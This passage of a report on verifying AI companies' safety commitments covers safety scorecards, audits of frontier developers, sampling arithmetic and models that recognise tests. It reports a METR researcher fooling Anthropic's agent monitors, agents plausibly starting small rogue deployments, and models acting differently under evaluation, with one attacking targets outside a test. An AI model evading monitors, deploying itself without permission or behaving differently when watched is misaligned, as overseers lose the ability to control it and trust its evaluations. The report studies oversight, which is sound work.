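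The 54 per cent shows that companies were willing to write stronger promises, but not that any one company could keep them all at once. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best mark went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies further from the frontier may face less pressure to carry out what they write, which would make ambitious promises easier to make.

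This study measures only documents, and only part of their quality. A company could earn a good mark for defining a danger threshold even if it set the threshold so high that no model would ever reach it. It could also break its promises without losing points. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. A company with careful engineers but a thin framework would score too low.

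Missing evidence is easier to handle when a study grades the framework itself, because a promise that isn't in the text can be scored as absent. But the study left out companies with no framework. Six companies, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), had promised at the Seoul summit to publish one and had not done so. Counting them as zeros would lower the median from 18 to about 14 per cent. Their failure to publish is also one of the few breaches that an outsider can establish without access to a company.

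One researcher made the first marks for three of the four groups of criteria, and another did so for governance. Two more then reviewed all the marks for consistency. Nobody marked the frameworks a second time independently, so the study has no agreement rate to compare with the White House study's 75.6 per cent. It does publish a quotation and an explanation for each of its 780 marks, so readers can check them. The marks for G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 per cent, may be worth checking first because SaferAI helped to write its framework, as the researchers disclose.

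The scores also age quickly. Anthropic's 34 per cent belongs to version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses what companies do as well as what they publish. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year. The July 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June, including news reports and the results of independent safety tests, and sent companies a survey of 35 questions. Seven outside experts volunteered to read the evidence and grade the companies from A+ to F.

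Each reviewer gave a company one grade in each domain that matched the reviewer's expertise. The institute converted the grades to numbers, with 4.0 for an A and 0 for an F, and averaged them to get a domain score. It then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score. The table shows the results overall and for two of the domains.

| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Answered survey |
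|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | C- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | C- | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | No |

Letter grades make some small differences look large. The institute appears to round down, so OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, although one passage of the index gives it a C+. Rounding to the nearest grade would have raised Anthropic to a B- and given xAI a passing grade. Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba Cloud is about as large as the effect of one reviewer changing one domain grade by a single step.

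The current harms domain comes closest to measuring how companies behave. It covers models' results on other organisations' safety tests and companies' responses to serious incidents. Reviewers marked xAI down, for example, over reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of minors. The safety frameworks domain grades documents, using indicators SaferAI developed. Meta did noticeably better on its framework than on current harms, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no framework, did better on current harms.

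The other domains mix the two. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but reviewers lowered its governance grade because the company had enforced an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it. The information-sharing domain includes whether a company signed certain pledges, endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and answered the institute's survey. None of these shows whether a company followed its safety protocol. The overall grade is better understood as a panel's opinion of a company's general approach to safety than as a compliance rate.

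Reviewers had no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain and could emphasise whatever they thought most important. This lets an expert give a grave failure the weight it deserves, which a fixed formula might not. But two reviewers could also agree on every fact and still give different grades. Averaging then hides the disagreement, because a company that gets a B from one reviewer and a D from the other receives a C, the same as a company that both graded C.

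The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't measure how much the reviewers disagreed or whether any one of them changed a result. This matters more because some panel members have taken public positions on AI policy. One of the seven is the president of Encode, whose general counsel sided against OpenAI in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. That doesn't show any grade was unfair, but publishing the spread of grades would let readers judge for themselves.

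The index has no fixed rule for missing evidence either. Some reviewers found little to evaluate in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at those companies. All three got an F. Chinese companies may also publish little because the state expects them to follow its regulations and standards more than to publish voluntary promises. The institute gave reviewers a summary of those rules but let them decide how much the rules should count.

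The survey was meant to fill some of the gaps, and five of the nine companies answered it. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies also took part in the previous edition. xAI did not answer, for the first time since the index began. Mistral, which came last in its first appearance, told AFP that the index does not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify. Some indicators, such as those on protecting safeguards from users who retrain a model, could therefore be a poor fit, but that doesn't explain why Mistral has no published safety framework.

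Even if the companies answered every question, the institute would still depend on their honesty, because it can't verify individual claims and assumes that official reports are truthful.

### Do scorecards reward paperwork?

The main objection to scorecards is that a company can raise its score by publishing more and changing nothing else. The White House results are at least consistent with this. The six highest scores went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that publishes guidance partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments. Its members averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. The members may have behaved better or had more staff to write up what they did.

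Large companies publish far more research and model documentation than small ones, so Stelling and colleagues tried to limit this advantage by reading only the frameworks. But each score then depends on the wording of a single document, and a company can easily change "may" to "will" if nobody checks what it does afterwards. The researchers warn that public grading could encourage companies to make strong promises mainly for their reputation.

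Disclosure can also lower a company's mark. OpenAI was the only company to tell the Future of Life Institute how its external testing related to its internal use of models, and it revealed that external testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute then urged OpenAI to evaluate these risks earlier. Any rivals that had done the same, or had skipped the tests, avoided this criticism by staying silent. A company can therefore game a scorecard by publishing plenty of flattering material and leaving out the rest.

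Defenders of scorecards reply that if outsiders gave credit without evidence, a company that had done nothing could score as well as one that had done the work. Salesforce, for instance, cited its programme of rewards for finding security flaws as proof that it had kept a White House commitment. Wang and colleagues withheld the point because Salesforce had not specified that the programme covered its AI systems. Companies can often supply such details easily. Anthropic has a web page listing its voluntary commitments and the actions it has taken on each, and Wang and colleagues recommend that other companies do the same.

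This reply justifies withholding a point, but it doesn't justify treating the missing point as a breach. A scorecard would be fairer with separate marks for "shown to comply", "shown to be in breach" and "unknown". It would also be harder to game if raters gave full credit only for evidence that a company can't produce by itself, such as a signed report from an outside tester. Finding out whether a company complies where its mark is "unknown" requires access to its records, which an audit provides.

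The Future of Life Institute hopes that making companies' safety practices comparable will put pressure on their reputations. There is some evidence from another field that an index can help with this. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kogen, which found that an index ranking technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights gave campaigners clear and newsworthy information. Helping campaigners does not necessarily change companies, however, and companies under pressure can be expected to improve whatever the raters look at.

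A rater who rewards length and detail could give a company a higher score even though it has weakened its commitments. As legal deadlines approached in 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the institute's reviewers' finding that, over the same period, the first four of these companies had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development.

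## What an audit examines and how much confidence it gives

An audit is an independent, structured examination that uses non-public information and ends in a stated conclusion. An auditor can often answer questions that have to be marked "unknown" on a scorecard, but only for the parts of the company and the period the audit covers, and only to the extent that the auditor can verify what the company says.

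One of the best-documented examples in AI comes from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. In early 2026 it examined Anthropic's report on the sabotage risks of Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes how the work went. METR was judging Anthropic's argument that the risk was low, which is closer to an adequacy review than a compliance audit, but a compliance auditor would follow much the same steps.

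### From scope to follow-up

The auditor and the company first agree on a scope (which models, risks and dates the audit covers) and a standard to judge the company against. For a compliance audit, the standard would be a list of checkable requirements drawn from the company's framework or from a statute. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for frontier AI. They want auditors to choose their own methods and be free to widen the scope if they find something worrying, because a company could otherwise pass a narrow audit while a serious risk went unexamined. They also suggest that auditors write down their questions, measures and pass marks before seeing any results, which makes it harder to change them to fit the results.

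The company then gives the auditor access. On 11 February, Anthropic gave a small METR team its full report, including five passages it planned to withhold from the public. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel and asked for clarification or more information on more than two dozen points.

Next, the auditor tests the company's claims against the evidence behind them. Anthropic's main evidence about the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do on its own was a survey of 16 employees, which METR thought would not reliably catch dangerous new abilities. METR's questions also revealed faults that the report did not mention. Anthropic told METR privately that there were methodological problems in its experiment on whether the model could complete hidden side tasks without attracting attention, and that the model had probably done worse than reported. This made METR slightly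 less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. In a separate review that spring, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a "no", an error that someone who read only Anthropic's summary would have had little chance of noticing.

Before finishing, the auditor lets the company correct factual errors. METR sent Anthropic a draft on 25 February, Anthropic revised its own report by 3 March, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. This step protects companies from unfair findings but also gives them a chance to talk an auditor out of fair ones. Brundage and colleagues therefore want the company's objections documented and, where appropriate, included in the audit record. METR went further by publishing its reviews of both versions and recommending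 that people read the original. Readers can see which objections METR dropped and judge whether Anthropic had fixed a weakness or only changed the wording.

The auditor then reaches a conclusion and should state its scope, exclusions, reasoning and reservations. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", though it considered several of the supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That evidence did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model, so METR's conclusion can't show that the decision was well founded at the time.

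Publication can mean anything from a bare statement that a review took place to a detailed report with planned follow-up. Homewood and colleagues note that the findings of international peer reviews in the nuclear industry are confidential, though a power plant may disclose that it had one. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board, and in some cases to regulators, and a summary or redacted version to the public. METR's confidentiality agreement let Anthropic review the text before publication and veto it. Anthropic had METR reword only one minor point. It had also let METR announce the review from the start, so a veto would have been hard to hide.

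The last step is to follow up on the auditor's recommendations. METR, for example, recommended that Anthropic extend its monitoring of Claude Code, its coding tool, from 10 per cent to closer to 100 per cent. Such advice has little force unless a later auditor checks whether the company followed it. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company could also agree to delay certain actions, such as a release, until it complies in key areas.

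### What each kind of evidence proves

Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence for a compliance review into structural, procedural, operational and technical sources. The differences between these sources matter when a company has something to hide. Suppose a company called Halden releases a model in autumn, three days before its biology tests finish, and backdates the signature. The following spring, an auditor checks whether Halden followed the rule that testing must finish before release.

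Structural evidence concerns how a company intends to govern itself. It includes organisation charts, board minutes, published documents and signed statements from managers. At Halden, it would establish that the rule exists and that the head of security is responsible for it. A manager might also sign a statement that every release that year followed the rule, which gives the auditor someone to hold responsible if the statement is false. Halden would pass an audit based on this evidence, but the manager's statement is only as reliable as the manager's knowledge and honesty.

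The auditor can then ask for procedural evidence, such as process descriptions, internal reports, approval emails and request tickets, to check whether anyone put the rule into practice. Halden has a written release procedure, a test report and a signed form dated the day before the launch. These prove that a control exists and that someone completed the paperwork. A careful auditor might notice that the test report is dated later than the form, but someone willing to backdate the form could backdate the report too.

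Operational evidence comes from watching and talking to the people who do the work. An engineer might remember, for example, which day the test results arrived. However, Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may hold back because they fear retaliation, worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement or doubt that speaking up will change anything. The auditor could also ask staff to walk through a release from start to finish. If the release software lets them launch a model with no test result attached, the auditor knows that a breach was possible, but not whether one occurred.

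Technical evidence comes from the models and the computers they run on. Halden's testing system recorded the test finishing on Friday, and its release system recorded the launch on Tuesday. These logs prove the breach if nobody has altered them and both refer to the same version of the model. Repeating the test would be less useful, because it could confirm that the model scores 40 per cent but not when Halden first learned this. The logs also can't show whether the tests were any good, or whether someone with the authority had approved an exception. The auditor would need to go back to the procedural records for that.

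Homewood and colleagues outline reviews of three sizes. The smallest uses only structural sources, so Halden would pass. The middle review adds procedural documents and staff interviews, and would probably catch Halden only if the dates did not match or an employee spoke up. Only the largest includes technical sources. Homewood and colleagues rate organisation charts and process documents as low in confidentiality and system logs as high, so the evidence most likely to be conclusive is also among the hardest for a company to share.

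### How an audit of one part can mislead

An audit can be accurate about everything in its scope and still give readers a false picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, and they want auditors to examine the company as a whole to avoid it. They describe four ways this error happens.

An auditor may look only at the most visible or best-behaved system. Besides its main product, a frontier developer runs research models, versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public gets. TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological-weapons questions did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 people gave feedback on its models. An auditor who tested only the public version of Claude could have correctly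 reported that its filters worked, without learning that they were off on those platforms. The public knows about the gap because Anthropic disclosed it.

Settings may also change after the test. Suppose an auditor tests Halden's model with a filter that blocks any answer it rates as at least 30 per cent likely to be dangerous. A month later, after customers complain about refusals, Halden raises the threshold to 60 per cent. The model is the same, but answers rated between 30 and 60 per cent now get through. Adding a search tool or changing the model's standing instructions can affect safety as much.

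Parts of an AI system that are safe separately can be unsafe together. A model might refuse to carry out a cyberattack when a user asks for one in a chat, but complete the same attack inside software that breaks it into small steps, because no step looks harmful alone. An auditor who tests a model in isolation could also make the company look worse than it is, because a model with worrying tendencies may pose little risk inside a system with strong controls.

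Lastly, a company could protect its public service with logins, usage limits and abuse monitoring but keep the model weights on poorly guarded servers. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without those protections. Brundage and colleagues point out that at least two frontier developers have had AI research stolen.

To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to combine evidence about a company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. Hardware records can expose activity that nobody mentioned. If a company can account for only 90 per cent of its computing time, the auditor should ask what the rest was used for, because the gap could be a bookkeeping error or an undisclosed training run.

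This broad view matters for compliance as well as for risk. For example, an auditor who sees only the models that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decided to cover can't check whether the group wrongly left one out. But with the same budget, an audit team has less time for each part of a larger company. Brundage and colleagues accept that some audits will be narrower, as long as the auditors explain how their findings relate to the rest of the company.

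### Four levels of assurance

An audit's assurance level is how much confidence its conclusion deserves. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The last column of the table gives their January 2026 estimates of when each would be feasible. The estimates for the top two assume that significant investment would begin soon after.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | What the auditor can and cannot rule out | Readiness |
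|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Tests for dangerous abilities; limited attempts to defeat safeguards; interviews with key staff | Can rule out glaring gaps, but not hidden systems or intentional concealment | Available |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to the internals of key systems; samples of test logs; decision records; staff in several departments | Repeat a sample of the company's tests; check that the audited model is the deployed one; trace how staff made decisions | Can rule out carelessness and cherry-picked results in the areas examined, but not sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
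| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous monitoring of models and computing use; review of major decisions as they happen | Can rule out most concealment, but not tampering with the monitoring itself or collusion | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams; inspections at short notice | Tamper-evident logs; checks on hardware; rewards for whistleblowers | Can rule out deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs, but not wholly new ways of cheating | Possibly late 2027 |

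The level describes the auditor's confidence, not the company's merit. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-1 is too low for many compliance questions because auditors at that level take the company's statements largely at face value. Halden's backdated signature would probably go undetected. Their example of an AAL-2 conclusion includes confirmation that the company followed its release rule for a particular deployment, which is what an auditor would need to establish at Halden. Even an AAL-2 auditor would catch the backdating only if they picked the autumn release for inspection. If Halden's staff had also rewritten the logs, it would probably take an AAL-3 audit to detect that.

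Most published assessments fall at or near the bottom of this scale. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot sabotage report in October 2025, it obtained extra non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first AAL-1 audits, though three of their paper's contributors worked at METR. The Opus 4.6 review fits the same level, since METR spent three weeks on a report about one model and relied heavily on what Anthropic supplied.

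METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a rogue deployment on a small scale, but couldn't make it very hard to stop.

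This exercise resembles AAL-2 in breadth, because METR looked at internal systems and company practices instead of one public model. But METR assessed only one type of risk, the assessment window was one month, and any company could withdraw without the public being told. Companies could also remove non-public information from the report, and METR mentioned these redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. A single level poorly describes an audit with good access to models but little power to insist on answers. A report could instead grade access, duration and methods separately.

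METR's deepest published access concerned a single control. METR had a researcher work inside Anthropic for several weeks, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour (METR progress report, 2026). Acting in place of a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors couldn't see the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR thinks they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had, so current models would find the same attack very hard. An auditor could not have learned any of this from a description of the monitoring system alone.

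None of these assessments meets AAL-2 in full, and none was designed to determine whether a company had followed its safety framework. They show that companies will give outsiders substantial access, but the outsiders used it mainly to judge risk. An auditor with the same access could request the testing and release logs and use them to settle some compliance questions fairly quickly.

### How long a conclusion lasts

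An audit finding about a past event stays true, but it doesn't show that nothing has changed since. Even if Halden finished its tests before the spring release, it may not have done so in autumn, and the spring model may no longer run with the settings the auditor saw. Brundage and colleagues warn that conclusions about a changing system can become misleading within days or weeks.

An audit's conclusions may already be old when they are published. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered events only up to 15 July. Commenting on the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi (2026) wrote that this gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. Outside review adds further delay. METR did not publish its review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February report until 8 May.

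The delay had one advantage. If METR had relied only on the evidence in the report, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. By the time METR published, its own tests and the absence of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating research in any key field had persuaded it that the risk was very low. More time can therefore make a conclusion about an old model more reliable, but also less relevant to what the company is doing now.

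Auditors can check a company at fixed intervals, after particular events or continuously. Illinois's law requires an audit every year. If a company starts breaching a rule on a random day, the next yearly audit will begin six months later on average, and up to a year later. A company that releases a model every two months could release six in a year. Brundage and colleagues recommend annual or twice-yearly checks for things that change slowly, such as governance, safety culture and security.

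For releases, training runs and serious incidents, they recommend that the event trigger a review. This suits Halden's rule well, because an auditor who had to confirm the test results before each launch could stop a breach instead of discovering it in spring. But someone has to decide what counts as an event. A company could describe a new model as a minor update, and some important changes don't look like events.

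Continuous checking uses software to monitor things that can change at any hour, such as filter settings and the model's responses. The gap in Anthropic's contractor filters shows how the three approaches differ. It lasted about eleven months, so a yearly audit would very likely have fallen within it, but would have found it only if the auditor had asked about the contractor platforms. A review triggered by public releases could easily have missed those platforms. Software that checked every hour whether the filters were running could have raised an alarm on the first day, if someone had put the platforms on its list.

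Brundage and colleagues also propose that an audit's conclusion lapse automatically if the conditions behind it change. The auditor would list those conditions, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the model. A material change to any of them would suspend or downgrade the conclusion until the auditor had reviewed it. But there is no consensus on which changes are material. The conclusion will almost always be suspended if every filter adjustment counts, but if only a new model counts, it will remain in force despite Halden's decision to raise its filter threshold from 30 to 60 per cent.

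How often to audit also depends on where the risk comes from. METR designed its exercise with the four companies to be repeated periodically, regardless of public releases, because a model can cause harm inside a company before it is released. METR expected agents to become substantially better at sustaining a rogue deployment within months, and tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

### Deep access and the protection of secrets

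The risk that a company's secrets will be leaked or stolen grows with the number of people who see them and computers that store them. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That figure covers third parties in general, so we can't tell from it how often auditors were responsible. Homewood and colleagues also describe a case involving a compliance review, in which an Amazon Web Services insider noticed a weakness and later exploited it to reach sensitive Capital One banking data.

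AI assessors have had incidents of their own. In February 2026, METR (2026) described how it protects companies' information. It sorts information into six confidentiality levels, uses codenames for unreleased models, and lets only the researchers evaluating a model see its outputs. It also has security tests and audits at least once a year. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier that year.

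The first began in March, when a METR researcher put an application on a personal server and its login check failed. An attacker found the server, stole a key for using publicly available models and spent about $600,000 in credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice, partly because its ordinary work also uses models very heavily. METR's internal barriers limited the damage because the researcher had no access to sensitive models or information.

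In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing their logins. During the same period, a flaw in one of METR's websites exposed a database that was supposed to hold only material from non-sensitive models but also contained some sensitive model outputs. METR believes that the attackers did not find the flaw or read the data. An independent researcher found the flaw and told METR, which has since hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones.

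A company can reduce these risks by controlling how auditors work. Homewood and colleagues suggest supervised reading rooms, background checks, limits on what each reviewer can open and a record of every file they read. Brundage and colleagues add monitored laptops supplied by the company and "clean teams", a practice from company mergers. Only the few people on a clean team see the most sensitive material, and they take no part in certain decisions.

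These controls can conflict with the purpose of an audit. A record of every file an auditor opens helps the company trace a leak, but it also shows the company which releases the auditor suspects. Staff could then prepare explanations or remove documents the auditor has not yet requested. This would be less of a problem if someone outside the company's management held the record and opened it only after a suspected leak.

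Cryptography can remove part of the conflict. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the first "double-blind" evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. One of its partners was AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits. According to Fortune (2026), AVERI's founder is Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. The test used a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that can process data without revealing it to the operator. OpenMined's software handled the submission, approval and running of the tests, according to its *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

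MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarizes how the process worked. The parties approved the code that would run in the enclave, and the hardware proved that this code was running. The encrypted test questions and model weights then went into the enclave. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the results of its test. Google could not train its model on the questions, and AVERI never saw the weights.

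This solves a real problem, because a company that has seen a test can prepare its model for it. But the pilot covered only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, and two sets of questions, one from the industry group MLCommons and one from Singapore's AI Safety Institute. It did not cover Google's records or decisions, so it tested one audit tool and would not amount to an AAL-1 audit by itself. An enclave of this kind would not have exposed Halden's breach, which concerned when the tests finished, not what the model scored. The same technique might help if auditors could run approved code on a company's logs, for example to count launches that came before their test results. They would still need to know that the company had supplied all the logs.

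Secrecy also limits what the public learns. METR partly addressed this in its Opus 4.6 review by judging Anthropic's redactions, so readers have to trust METR but don't have to rely on Anthropic alone. METR asked whether Anthropic's stated reasons were sound, whether the downsides of disclosure outweighed the public's interest, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's main disagreements. Anthropic had labelled four of the five redactions as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR found them reasonable overall, though it thought Anthropic could have published some of one passage with little downside.

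Brundage and colleagues argue that if a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as auditors do in finance. If Halden refused to show its test logs and offered no secure way to inspect them, the auditor would count this against Halden instead of relying on the signed form. Otherwise a company that would probably be found in breach could pass by calling the evidence confidential. An auditor can apply this rule only if the company cannot cancel the audit or suppress the report, and companies in the 2026 pilots kept at least one of those powers.

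## How likely an audit is to miss a breach

Even an auditor with full access seldom has time to read every record. A frontier developer might keep thousands of log entries showing who opened the model weights or whether a filter was running at a given hour. The auditor reads a sample and draws a conclusion about the rest. Simple arithmetic gives the chance of a false pass, where the full set of records contains a breach but the sample does not.

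### The arithmetic of sampling

Suppose that a share r of a company's records break a rule, and the auditor draws n of them at random. Each draw has a chance of 1 − r of turning up a compliant record, so the chance that all n are compliant is (1 − r)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one breach is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of the records break the rule, an auditor who reads ten has about a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of finding at least one that does. Reading 59 records raises the chance to 95 per cent. If only 1 per cent of the records break the rule, the auditor must read 299 for the same chance.

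The US Food Safety and Inspection Service uses this formula to plan its sampling. Its *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020) rearranges the formula to give the sample size, n = log(1 − P) ÷ log(1 − r). For a 95 per cent chance of detecting at least one violation, n is roughly 3 ÷ r.

| Share of records in breach | Sample for a 90% chance | Sample for a 95% chance | Sample for a 99% chance |
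|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Financial auditors work with similar numbers. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for auditors of companies listed in the United States. Under its *AS 2315*, an auditor who finds no breaches in 60 records may conclude that the true rate is unlikely to exceed 5 per cent. Two or more breaches could rule out that conclusion. But 5 per cent is an example of a tolerable rate for accounting controls, where a payment without a signature may still be proper. Few people would call it tolerable if one in 20 of those who opened a model's weights had no permission. An auditor has to decide what breach rate would matter before choosing a sample size.

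### Why one decisive breach needs a full check

For some rules, no rate of breaches is acceptable. Halden, the invented company, must finish its biology tests before every release, because even one release without them could cause harm. If Halden releases six models in a year, one of them before finishing the tests, an auditor who checks two of the six at random has a two-in-three chance of missing the breach.

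If one of N records contains a breach, an auditor who reads n of them has an n ÷ N chance of finding it, so a 95 per cent chance requires reading 95 per cent of the records. Aslam, Popa and Rivest (2007) derived a simple formula for small sets of records while studying how to audit elections. For 100 records, it gives a sample of 95 if there is one breach, 78 if there are two and 45 if there are five. If there is one breach among six releases, the auditor has to check all six to have at least a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

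The PCAOB has auditors individually examine any item for which the risk of sampling isn't justified, such as one large enough to make the accounts wrong by itself. In an AI safety audit, major releases belong in that group. There are few of them, so the auditor can check each one against the test logs with little work and sample the access records and filter checks, which number in the thousands.

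### When the formula fails

The formula holds only if every record has the same chance of selection. If Halden picks the 59 files and knows which ones are bad, the chance of finding a breach is close to zero. A company can produce the same result unintentionally, for example by sending the files that are easiest to find, which probably come from its tidiest teams.

An audit can also miss a breach because records are missing. Halden keeps a folder of reports on finished tests. A release without a test leaves no report, so an auditor could read the whole folder and find nothing wrong. The auditor should start from the list of releases and look for the matching test. PCAOB describes the same mistake in accounting, where an auditor looks for unrecorded sales in the record of sales. That auditor should start from the shipping documents and look for the matching sale.

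When a company can't produce a record selected for audit, PCAOB's auditors first look for another way to check the item. If there is none, they ordinarily count it as a breach. Three such records in a sample of 60 would be enough to fail a company at the 5 per cent rate.

Breaches can also cluster. Suppose Halden has 20 teams with 50 records each, and one team breaks the rule every time, so 5 per cent of all records are breaches. A random draw of 59 records from the whole company still has about a 95 per cent chance of catching this. But an auditor who saves time by visiting three teams and reading 20 records at each has only a 15 per cent chance. If the auditor instead read three records from every team, also 60 in total, they would be certain to catch the offending team.

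Finally, the auditor may examine a breach and not recognise it. If the auditor recognises only half of the breaches, r in the formula falls by half, and a sample of 59 gives a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one, instead of 95. If Halden backdates its forms and the auditor reads only forms, the chance is zero however many the auditor reads.

### What to believe after a clean audit

The probability that a company with a clean audit complied depends both on the audit's chance of catching a breach and on how likely a breach was beforehand. Bayes' rule combines the two. A clean result from an audit with a 95 per cent chance of catching a breach therefore does not mean that the company is 95 per cent likely to have complied.

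Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Halden is careless, meaning that it breaks the rule in 5 per cent of its records, and a 70 per cent chance that it never breaks it. An auditor draws ten records at random and all are clean. A careless Halden would get this result 60 per cent of the time and a compliant Halden always would, so the chance that Halden is careless is now:

(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.18 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 20%

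The audit has lowered the reader's estimate of the chance that Halden is careless from 30 per cent to only 20 per cent. With 59 clean records, it would fall to 2 per cent. A reader who started at 90 per cent would still put the chance at about 30 per cent after the same 59 records. If a careless Halden broke the rule in only 1 per cent of its records, 59 clean ones would lower the first reader's estimate only to 19 per cent.

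If Halden chose the records, the reader's estimate should stay at about 30 per cent, because a careless company would have passed too. The same problem arises, to a lesser degree, when an auditor softens findings to keep a client. An audit report is therefore hard to use unless it indicates roughly how often the same audit would have passed a company in breach, which is roughly what an assurance level describes.

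### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently when it is tested, unlike a log entry, which stays the same when an auditor reads it. Many protocols tie safeguards to test results, so if a model performs below its ability during a test, a company can follow its protocol exactly and still release the model with too few safeguards.

Current models often notice that they are being tested. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the evaluation group Apollo Research spent three days testing it for deception and sabotage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1 per cent of samples, and in 50.6 per cent at the highest reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model either way. Zvi notes in *GPT-6.2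 Astra and Sol* that the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognising tests.

In one of Apollo's tasks, Astra falsified no data labels in 20,000 runs where the instructions explained the harm that false labels would do. By the sampling formula, at least one case would probably have appeared if the true rate were above about 0.015 per cent. But that bound covers only that task with those instructions, and it applies outside the test only if Astra behaves the same way there.

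Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, put Astra in simulated hacking exercises, where it sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the targets might be fake. If it attacks such targets only when it correctly judges them to be fake, the result is much less worrying. However, other companies' models have wrongly described a real environment as simulated before overstepping, so the institute left open whether Astra would attack real targets too.

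Models may also respond differently depending on who seems to be asking. In August 2026, the non-profit lab Transluce published *User awareness in frontier models*, an experiment on this by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues. They gave Anthropic's Claude a user's email address, name and background through its coding tool, then asked the same questions under 280 identities. A quarter were well-known people in AI, a quarter invented people at the same organisations, a quarter celebrities from other fields, and a quarter invented members of the general public. Claude had four tasks of about 100 items each: predicting whether it would stick to a decision, estimating its chance of solving a hard problem, grading an answer, and handling a borderline harmful request.

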